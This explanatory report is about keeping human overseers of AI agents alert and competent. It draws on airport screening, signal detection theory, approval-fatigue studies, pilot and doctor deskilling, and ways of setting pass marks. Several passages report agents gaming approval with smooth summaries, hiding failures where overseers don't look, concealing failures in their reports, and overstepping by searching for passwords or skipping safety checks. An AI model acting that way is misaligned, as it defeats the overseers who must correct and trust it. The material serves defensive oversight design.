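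This rare-target effect differs from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's volunteers could miss a jump by looking away, but a radiologist's scan or an AI agent's request stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Researchers first attributed the rare-target effect to people becoming readier to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a newer explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when they rarely find anything.

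The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. That remedy was bursts of trials in which targets were common and volunteers learned whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms.

If one agent request in 1,000 is harmful and a company adds planted errors at a rate of 3 percent, its engineers will see about 30 times as many faults as before. Because the frequency of faults affects performance, planting errors may make engineers better at catching real faults. But the results then describe engineers who expect to find faults, and performance may drop if the company stops planting errors.

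Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested how far the benefit extends. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted trials raised the share of displays with a target from 20 to 40 percent, and the students' hit rate on the other trials rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. The improvement did not depend on telling students about their mistakes, which suggests that the higher frequency of targets was the main cause. But in another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter.

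An AI company that planted only dangerous deletions could therefore end up with engineers who watch closely for deletions but are no better at noticing a leaked password. The students also saw far more planted targets than airport screeners do, so planting targets at a rate of 3 percent may help less. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than those without it. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

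### Ability to detect and willingness to refuse

Hit rates also don't account for false alarms, so an engineer who refused every request would catch every planted error. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that individual screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0 to 19 percent of bags without a planted threat. A screener who stops one bag in five will find more planted guns than an equally skilled colleague who rarely stops one.

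Signal detection theory measures an overseer's ability to tell faulty requests from sound ones separately from their willingness to refuse. It assumes that every request looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree. Faulty requests look more suspicious on average, but the levels of suspicion for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"). The level of suspicion at which the overseer refuses, measured from the midpoint between the centers, is the response criterion, c. A positive c means that they lean towards approving.

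A hit is a faulty request that the overseer refuses, and a false alarm is a sound request that they refuse. With H as the hit rate and F as the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose that early in the shift an engineer refuses 80 percent of faulty requests and 10 percent of sound ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. By the end of the shift, the hit rate has fallen to 60 percent. What this means depends on the false alarms:

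| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Late, with as many false alarms as before | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Late, with fewer false alarms | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |

If the engineer still refuses 10 percent of sound requests, d′ has dropped by more than a quarter. They have become worse at telling good requests from bad, as one would expect from someone who is tired or has stopped reading. If they now refuse only 3 percent of sound requests, d′ has hardly changed, and they want stronger evidence before refusing. Both changes are dangerous because misses have doubled from 20 to 40 percent in either case. Rest is more likely to help with the first change, since the second can happen to a fully rested person who has learned that faults are rare or that refusals annoy colleagues.

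To calculate d′, a company needs some requests that it knows are safe. Airports have a similar problem with cabin bags. They can't assume that an alarm on a bag without a planted threat is false, because the screener may have found a real one. Screeners of checked luggage don't see the bag itself, so the software can show them complete stored images. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, half of those images showed harmless bags, which gave an accurate false alarm rate. An AI company could likewise mix in old requests that experts have confirmed as safe.

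### How many planted errors a verdict needs

Suppose the engineer reviews 240 requests in an eight-hour shift, and the company plants errors at 2.9 percent, the target rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. That gives about seven planted errors a night. Assume a fit engineer catches 80 percent of them and an unfit one 50 percent. If the company fails anyone who catches four or fewer, it will detect 77 percent of unfit engineers, but it will also fail 15 percent of fit ones. If it fails only those who catch three or fewer, it will fail just 3 percent of fit engineers but miss half of the unfit ones.

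With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 27, both kinds of mistake would fall to about 2 percent. But at seven errors a night, collecting 40 results takes almost six shifts. The score is then an average over more than a week of work, which is little evidence of whether the engineer is fit tonight. A smaller problem is that analysts have to adjust a perfect score before calculating d′, because z(100%) is infinite.

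Data from airports suggest even larger numbers. Buser and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. The table converts their averages into shifts for the engineer, assuming that planted requests behave like planted x-ray images.

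| Reliability | Planted images needed | Shifts at seven a night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, enough for a first indication | 125 | 18 |
| 0.8, the least advisable if someone's job depends on the result | 214 | 31 |
| 0.9, preferable in that case | 481 | 69 |

Reliability rises more slowly than the number of tests. Buser and colleagues found that it followed the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes:

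new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Starting from 0.7, doubling the number of planted errors raises reliability to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. Quadrupling it gives 2.8/3.1, or 0.90.

The planted errors also have to be hard enough. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage study, scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months, probably because almost everyone did very well. With a harder set of images for checked luggage, the correlation reached 0.70 within one month. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Some screeners may have improved, and others may have come to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

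Planted errors give useful results much sooner when a company pools the results across its staff. The Swiss aviation security research center CASRA (2018) describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An AI company could likewise use pooled results to learn when in a shift its engineers start to miss more planted errors. It could then shorten everyone's shifts without judging any individual.

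### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

The largest experiment of this kind in AI oversight comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent and warned of approval fatigue.

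Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

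The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early in a session about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command. Tiredness from a long run of requests can't explain most of these failures. The testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or cared little because the code wasn't theirs. Nearly all of them would probably have passed a reaction test at the start of the session.

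The experiment is weak evidence about any individual, since each tester saw only one planted command. The early and late figures also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether late testers had stopped reading or just become more reluctant to refuse. Anthropic used the results to justify making the filter the default, which gives it an interest in human review looking poor. Engineers responsible for a live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

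The 97 percent approval rate is much weaker evidence, because most of what a good agent asks for deserves approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A perfect overseer approves the other 995, or 99.5 percent. Someone who refuses 30 at random approves 97 percent and has only a 3 percent chance of stopping any given harmful request. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became careless, that the agent improved, or that different commands now require approval.

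Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so the same people don't approve everything. It takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, while most single commands are harmless. The approval rate also leaves out commands that never led to an approval request. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set up a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

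A filter can also reduce the rare-target problem without planted errors. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and caught 83 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the filter would flag about 83 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those would find a real danger in about one case in six instead of one in 1,000, which should make it much easier to stay attentive. But the other 17 dangerous actions would never reach a person.

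### What review records can show

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them, and list ways to detect the decline. They did not test these methods, and they present two as new. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows why a warning sign alone proves little.

| Measure | Warning sign | Basis | Innocent explanation |
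|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter, or complex requests take no longer than simple ones | Studies of AI-assisted decisions | Practice |
| Disagreement rate | Refusals become rarer as the shift goes on | Research on repeated alerts in clinics | A better agent |
| Requests for more information | The overseer stops asking questions even when more is at stake | New proposal | The agent already gives the details |
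| Agent's writing style | Requests become more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires | New proposal | A software update |
| Planted errors | The overseer misses them | Airport screening and Anthropic's experiment | An unrealistic or very hard error |
| Audits | A second reviewer disagrees with past approvals | Internal audits of algorithms | The second reviewer is wrong |

Time per review is the easiest record to collect, and it is more informative when a company compares it with the length of the request. Suppose that at 10 p.m. the engineer spends 15 seconds on a 50-word request and 100 seconds on a 400-word one. At 4 a.m., they spend 8 seconds on a request of the first length and 9 on one of the second. Practice could explain the faster decision on the short request, but not on the long one. A long review, however, doesn't prove that the engineer was paying attention.

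The disagreement rate has the same small-sample problem as planted errors. An engineer who reviews 240 requests a night and refuses 3 percent of them refuses about seven. If five of those refusals come in the first half of the shift and two in the second, it looks as if the engineer is tiring. But if refusals were equally likely in both halves, a split at least that uneven would occur on 45 percent of nights. The same pattern over several months would be much better evidence of fatigue.

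Mitchell and colleagues also describe how an agent may learn to write smooth summaries that tired people accept, if its developer treats approvals as a sign of success during training. Approval rates would then rise while oversight got worse, so the researchers want to track changes in the agent's style as well as in the overseer's behavior.

The main weakness of the approval rate is that nobody knows how many requests deserved refusal. Audits can help with this. A rested expert could thoroughly examine a random sample of 300 approved requests. If none were harmful, the company could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all approvals were. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, about three out of four such samples would contain no harmful requests, so an audit can easily miss rare mistakes.

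Review records cost little and don't interrupt the work, so a company could use them to decide when to check an overseer more closely. They are too ambiguous to justify failing an overseer without other evidence, and they become less useful once overseers know which numbers managers watch. Like cameras, they are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

### Planting errors in live AI work

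A gun planted in an airport screening test is only an image on the screener's screen, so missing it endangers nobody. Faults planted in AI work are harder to contain. If an engineer misses a bug that the company hid in code under review, the bug could end up in the product. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the command never ran anything dangerous. A company can make approval requests similarly safe by disconnecting the "approve" button while a planted request is on screen. For code and documents, it would need a list of every planted fault and an automatic block that doesn't depend on the overseer.

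Catching a planted error can cause trouble too. An engineer who believes that an agent is stealing passwords may wake the security team or shut down a service that customers need. A message should therefore reveal the test as soon as the engineer refuses, as it does at airports, and the real request should follow. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was planted. Similarly, an engineer who refuses a truly harmful request and sees no message could decide that it was fine. Occasional tests without a message, like the airport's covert tests, would discourage that assumption.

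The company needs a steady supply of realistic errors to plant, and could model them on Anthropic's log of its agent's past mistakes. Examples include a vague instruction to tidy up old branches that leads to a mass deletion, a search for other people's passwords after a login fails, and a retry that skips a safety check. The company would have to match the agent's current writing style and update the collection whenever the model changed. It should also keep the results from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent able to predict what overseers won't inspect could hide its failures there, and a record of missed planted errors would help it make that prediction. If the company trains the agent on approvals, it also needs to remove the answers to planted requests from the training data.

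Planting errors as often as airports do adds little work. Seven planted requests a night, at two minutes each, take 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Planting 40 a night to assess one engineer quickly would take 80 minutes, and a real request might wait while the engineer dealt with a planted one. The company should stop planting errors during an emergency.

Trust is harder to measure. Engineers who discover a secret test may feel tricked, and some may start to treat every alarming request as another exercise. The screeners at Buser's airport knew that TIP measured their performance, and their TIP results still predicted how they did in covert tests. An AI company can likewise announce that it plants errors, explain what happens after a miss, and keep only the timing secret.

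## Checking that skill, knowledge and grasp of the situation are current

An engineer who is rested, sober and paying close attention may still miss a planted error because their skill, knowledge of the system or grasp of the situation is out of date. They may not have restored a database in two years, may be used to a model that the company replaced last week, or may have started their shift ten minutes ago and not know what the agent did overnight. Each goes out of date at a different speed, so a company has to check them at different times and in different ways.

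### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines lose skill, using examples mainly from industrial plants and some from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practiced skill, but the machine now does the work that used to provide the practice, so experienced operators slowly become inexperienced. They usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual.

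Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve facts more easily the more often they use them. They also learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Mitchell and colleagues have the same worry about people who use AI agents from the start of their careers.

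Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, describes a similar problem for soldiers, who must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

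### Which skills fade in pilots

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of that argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation the pilots could use.

The 16 pilots still steered fairly well by hand, although only two said they ever practiced with all the aids off. Without those aids, they strayed from course on 1 of 48 occasions during the arrival. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight in their heads. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route, nearly all could still work the equipment. But four did not set the approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and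 six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot avoided all the errors of this kind that the researchers recorded. None of the 16 said they ever practiced navigating this way.

The researchers also switched off the warnings for instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three failures:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | What followed |
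|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, but many then failed to work out what it was or to deal with it in time. Those whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

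Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so some of these weaknesses may be old. But all 16 pilots had once trained thoroughly in radio navigation. An experiment published in 1971, which the team took as its model, also found that mental skills faded much more than steering after four months without flying. An AI overseer relies almost entirely on mental skills, such as recalling procedures, tracking what has been done and recognizing what is abnormal. An engineer may still type commands fluently but have forgotten how to diagnose a failed restore.

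### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months or so before the software arrived, 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, the same doctors found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they did without the software. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

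This before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Poland also suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

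Another figure in the study is a reason for caution. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. The software may have only partly made up for a loss of attention, or workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection whether the software was on or off.

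Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had the software and 27.2 percent after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9 percent before and 36.3 percent after, which was not a significant change after adjusting for differences between patients. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese hospital. Pedersen and colleagues object that ordinary learning over such a long time could hide a loss.

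The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once the AI is gone, though their data are also compatible with a modest lasting loss among experienced doctors. AI may even help people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

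van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors who rely on AI for detection may simply put their attention elsewhere. In their view this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

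The case for testing overseers without AI holds whichever explanation is right. If detection falls on days without AI, patients are worse off whether the doctors have lost a skill or only stopped looking as hard. These doctors were still examining patients themselves, but an engineer who only approves an agent's requests gets much less practice and may lose skills faster than the colonoscopy results suggest.

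### How reactor operators and pilots stay current

Nuclear power and aviation require recent practice and regular tests, even without proof that a particular person has lost a skill. The eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* contains the rules for operators of US power reactors. The rules for airline pilots in the table are the standard ones in Part 121 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but airlines can get approval for an alternative training program.

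| | Reactor operators | Airline captains |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days |
| Return after a lapse | At least 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |
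| Tests | An operating test every year and a written exam in each requalification program, which lasts up to 24 months | A proficiency check every 12 months, and either a check or simulator training every 6 months |
| Where it counts | One plant | One type of aircraft |

Under the eCFR, a shift counts towards the operators' minimum only if the operator holds a post on the shift crew that requires a license. Observing a shift does not count. But an operator could work five uneventful shifts without touching an emergency control, so the default requalification program also lists events that each operator must practice. Operators must practice startups, shutdowns, coolant leaks and power failures every year, and rarer events such as a stuck control rod every two years. They can practice on a simulator if it closely resembles their own control room. Plants may replace the default program with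 one based on their own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it.

The NRC is revising its rules on operator licenses. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, gave April as the date for a proposal. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, by September the agency had moved the proposal to 14 September and planned a final rule for 31 March 2027.

An AI company could copy the structure of these rules more easily than the numbers, because nobody knows how many shifts a quarter keep an overseer competent. Hours spent approving routine requests should count for little. A more useful minimum would be a number of difficult cases each quarter, such as diagnosing a failed run or restoring a database by hand. Recorded or simulated cases could make up any shortfall. The cases should vary, because familiar exercises did not help Casner's pilots. An engineer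 returning from three months' leave could work a few shifts alongside a colleague before approving anything alone.

### When the model changes

A reactor operator's license covers a single plant, and the requalification program must keep operators informed of changes to its design and procedures. An AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the screen the engineer sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that systems built on large language models have abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, and that they fail in new ways. After the model is replaced, the engineer's experience may mislead them. For example, if the old model sent a separate request for each deletion, but the new one lists ten steps in one request and puts the deletion seventh, an engineer who has learned to skim the first line will miss it.

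This part of competence should therefore expire when the system changes, not on a fixed date. Before a first shift with the new model, the engineer could read a short list of the changes and then judge ten recorded requests, including some where the new model was wrong. The same applies when the agent gains access to new tools or data. On the first day the company will have few examples of the new model's mistakes, so it would have to collect some in a trial beforehand and audit more approvals than usual in the early weeks. It would also need to record the model version and ask the vendor to announce updates, so that it knows when a change has happened.

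### Asking overseers what is going on

Situation awareness is harder to test because the right answers keep changing. The most widely used account of the concept, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), takes place in a simulator. The simulation freezes and the screens go blank at a moment the operator can't predict. An air traffic controller might then have to say where each aircraft is and which two will soon come too close together. The examiner compares the answers with the simulator's record, and the exercise continues.

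In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues, operators answer questions while they work with their displays in view. They first signal that they have time for a question, and how long they take to do so roughly indicates how busy they are. They can look up the answer, so the main measure is how quickly they give it. Someone who is following events already knows the answer or knows where to look. But the questions add work and can draw operators' attention to something they would otherwise have missed.

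People who do well on such tests tend to perform better, but researchers disagree about how well the tests predict performance. In a 2021 review, Endsley concluded that SAGAT is sensitive and predictive. A 2022 meta-analysis led by Jonathan Bakdash found that the link between situation awareness and performance was modest on average and varied widely between studies.

Asking people what they are thinking about is even simpler and can be informative. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). With only 16 pilots, these figures are imprecise, and they don't show that mind wandering caused the errors. Engineers might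 also answer less honestly than study volunteers if they knew their answers affected their jobs.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an AI agent can often be paused, so a company could use Endsley's method during real work. It would pause the agent at a safe point, hide the log and ask the engineer what the agent has just done and what it will do next. Doing this once or twice a shift would take a few minutes. Before relying on the results, the company should check that engineers who answer well also catch more bad requests.

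### Taking over a long-running agent

People are especially likely to lack situation awareness when they have just taken over. Bainbridge reported that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene suddenly doesn't have this time and must act on very little information. Asking the new overseer a few questions at the handover can show whether they understand the current situation.

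Suppose an agent has spent 19 hours moving 10 million customer records to a new database. It has copied 9.96 million and set aside 40,000 that it could not convert. At 3 a.m. it asked to delete the old database, and the night engineer refused because the old database held the only copies of those 40,000 records. The agent's own summary reads "migration complete, minor exceptions logged". The day engineer arrives at 6:45, reads the log and talks to the night engineer. At 7:00 they put the log away and answer three questions:

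| Question | Adequate answer | Answer that reveals a gap |
|---|---|---|
| What state are the records in? | 40,000 exist only in the old database | "They've all been moved" |
| What did the night shift refuse, and why? | Deleting the old database, because those records would be lost | "Nothing important" |
| What will the agent probably ask for next, and when should you refuse? | To delete the old database; refuse until someone has moved and checked the remaining records | "Permission to finish" |

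The questions follow Endsley's division into perceiving, understanding and anticipating. The night engineer checks the answers against the log of what the agent did rather than the agent's own summary, because Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. Until the answers are adequate, only the night engineer can approve requests, but either engineer can pause the agent.

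A wrong answer should lead to another look at the log and a new question, not to a judgment that the engineer is unfit. Someone with a 90 percent chance of answering each of three questions correctly will still get at least one wrong 27 percent of the time, if the chances are independent. The questions should also change from day to day. Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers in a logbook without noticing what they are, and an engineer who answers the same three questions every morning could easily do the same.

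An engineer woken by a pager at 4 a.m. may have nobody to brief them. Before unlocking the "approve" button, the software could show a question about the earlier decisions that the action depends on. If the engineer can't answer it from the log, the request should wait. Some failures leave no time for questions. Bainbridge argued that the response has to be automatic if a failure unfolds within seconds, and that nobody should build the system if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

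### When the AI is better at the job

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, suggests asking whether overseers could still do the job without the AI. This is a sensible test for tasks that people do about as well as the AI. Where the AI does much better, though, nobody would qualify if overseers had to match it. The article reports that on a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 percent correctly and the leading model about 94 percent.

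Bainbridge had already noted that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this checking an "impossible task" and thought a person could at most judge whether the decisions were acceptable in a more general sense.

Making that judgement takes different knowledge from doing the work. A nurse can stop a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg without being able to perform the operation. Similarly, the day engineer doesn't need to write a better migration plan to see that the agent's would destroy the only copies of 40,000 records. They need to know which data matter, which actions are irreversible, and what the agent was supposed to do.

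A company can test this separately by replaying recorded runs up to a certain point and asking the engineer whether to approve the next step, pause the agent or request more information. Some steps should be dangerous and others odd but harmless, so that an engineer can't score well by pausing everything. Unlike a test that plants errors in live work, a replay can include disasters and can continue after the engineer misses a warning, to show how late they step in.

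Casner's results somewhat support testing recognition separately, because the pilots almost always noticed trouble even when they handled it badly. Pilots have to keep flying, but an overseer who notices trouble can often pause the agent and call someone more skilled. In such jobs, the person on duty may only need to recognize danger and stop the agent in time, as long as someone who can repair the damage is available.

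The approach fails when the danger is in the details of the work. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that encrypts customer data and introduces a flaw that only a specialist would recognize. An engineer who knows exactly which data matter will still approve it. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan reliably showed what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who can't check the work itself have little besides the plan and the tests to rely on.

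Recognizing a dangerous step probably depends more on being able to do the work in some tasks than in others. A company could find out by testing its overseers on both abilities. If those who can no longer do the work still stop nearly all the dangerous steps, the company can spend less on keeping up their manual skills. If they miss flaws that skilled colleagues catch, it has to keep them in practice or send such requests to a specialist. Testing competence can't help where even the best specialist would miss the flaw, so the company needs other protection there, such as making it impossible for the agent to delete the last copy of anything.

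## Setting the pass mark: false positives and missed impairment

A reaction test, an eyelid camera and a replayed run all produce a score, and the company has to decide which scores should keep an engineer off duty. A stricter pass mark catches more impaired engineers but also fails more fit ones. Even with a good test, most of the people who fail may be fit, because nearly everyone who takes it on a normal working day is fit.

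### Why most fails can be wrong

Suppose a company tests its engineers at the start of 1,000 shifts, and the engineer is impaired on 3 percent of them. The 3 percent is a guess, since nobody has measured the rate for AI overseers. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Fit | 97 | 873 | 970 |
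| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 fails are correct, about one in five. The test wrongly fails just one fit engineer in ten, but there are 32 times as many fit engineers as impaired ones. A pass lowers the chance of impairment from 3 percent to 0.7 percent.

The same calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of impaired people for each fit one:

odds after a fail = odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

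Here that gives 30/970 × 0.8/0.1, or about 1 to 4. The test multiplies the odds by eight whoever takes it, so the predictive value of a fail depends heavily on how common impairment was to begin with:

| Impaired among those tested | Fails that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 77% |

If a colleague has just seen an engineer nodding off, the last row may apply, and a fail is then strong evidence of impairment. The same score is much weaker evidence when it comes from a routine test of the whole team.

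When impairment is very rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as drunk driving shows. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800. A detector that was right about 99.9 percent of both drunk and sober drivers would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two out of three stops would be mistakes. NHTSA expects "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at that accuracy, but its own trip count implies far more. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 percent.

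### Adding another test

The obvious remedy is to test people again before acting on a fail. If the company uses two independent tests, each as accurate as the one above, the result depends on how it combines them:

| Rule | Impaired caught (of 30) | Fit people failed (of 970) | Fails that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Fail only those who fail both | 19 | 10 | 66% |
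| Fail anyone who fails either | 29 | 184 | 14% |

If engineers must fail both tests to be judged impaired, about two in three of those judgments are correct, but the tests catch only 64 percent of the impaired engineers instead of 80 percent. The second test adds little testing time, because only the 121 people who failed the first need to take it.

Those figures assume that a fit person who fails one test is no more likely than other fit people to fail the other. In practice, whatever caused the first failure often affects the second test too. An engineer with a stiff hand or a slow laptop will do badly on any test that involves pressing a button quickly. Suppose that 49 of the 97 fit engineers who failed once fail again for such reasons, and that 22 of the 24 impaired engineers who failed once also fail again. Then only 31 percent of the engineers who fail twice are impaired.

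Response speeds on the 3-minute and 10-minute PVT were closely correlated in the experiment by Benderoth and colleagues, so the two versions probably fail the same fit people. A company would learn more by following a failed reaction test with a different kind of check, such as a conversation with a trained assessor about sleep, illness and medication, or a few recorded requests for the overseer to judge.

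### What each mistake costs

Whether a one-in-five chance of impairment is enough to send someone home depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the engineer is impaired, given everything the company knows. Let F be the cost of a wrongful fail and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision. Failing the engineer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if they are fit. Passing them has an expected cost of p × M. The company should therefore fail the engineer when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

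p / (1 − p) > F / M

An overseer should fail the check when the odds that they are impaired exceed the harm from failing a fit person divided by the harm from passing an impaired one.

Suppose a wrongful fail costs $1,000, including a replacement's pay, the delay and the harm to the engineer. On a routine night, the agent requests only actions that a colleague can undo in the morning, and an impaired engineer's extra mistakes cost $500 on average. F/M is then 2. The odds that the engineer is impaired after one fail are about 0.25, well below 2, so the engineer should stay on.

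On another night, the agent is due to permanently delete backups. A wrong deletion would cost $2 million, and impairment raises the chance of one by a percentage point, so a miss costs $20,000 on average. F/M is now 0.05, below 0.25, so the same engineer with the same score should not approve requests. A single pass mark for all duties will be too strict for routine work or too lenient for irreversible actions.

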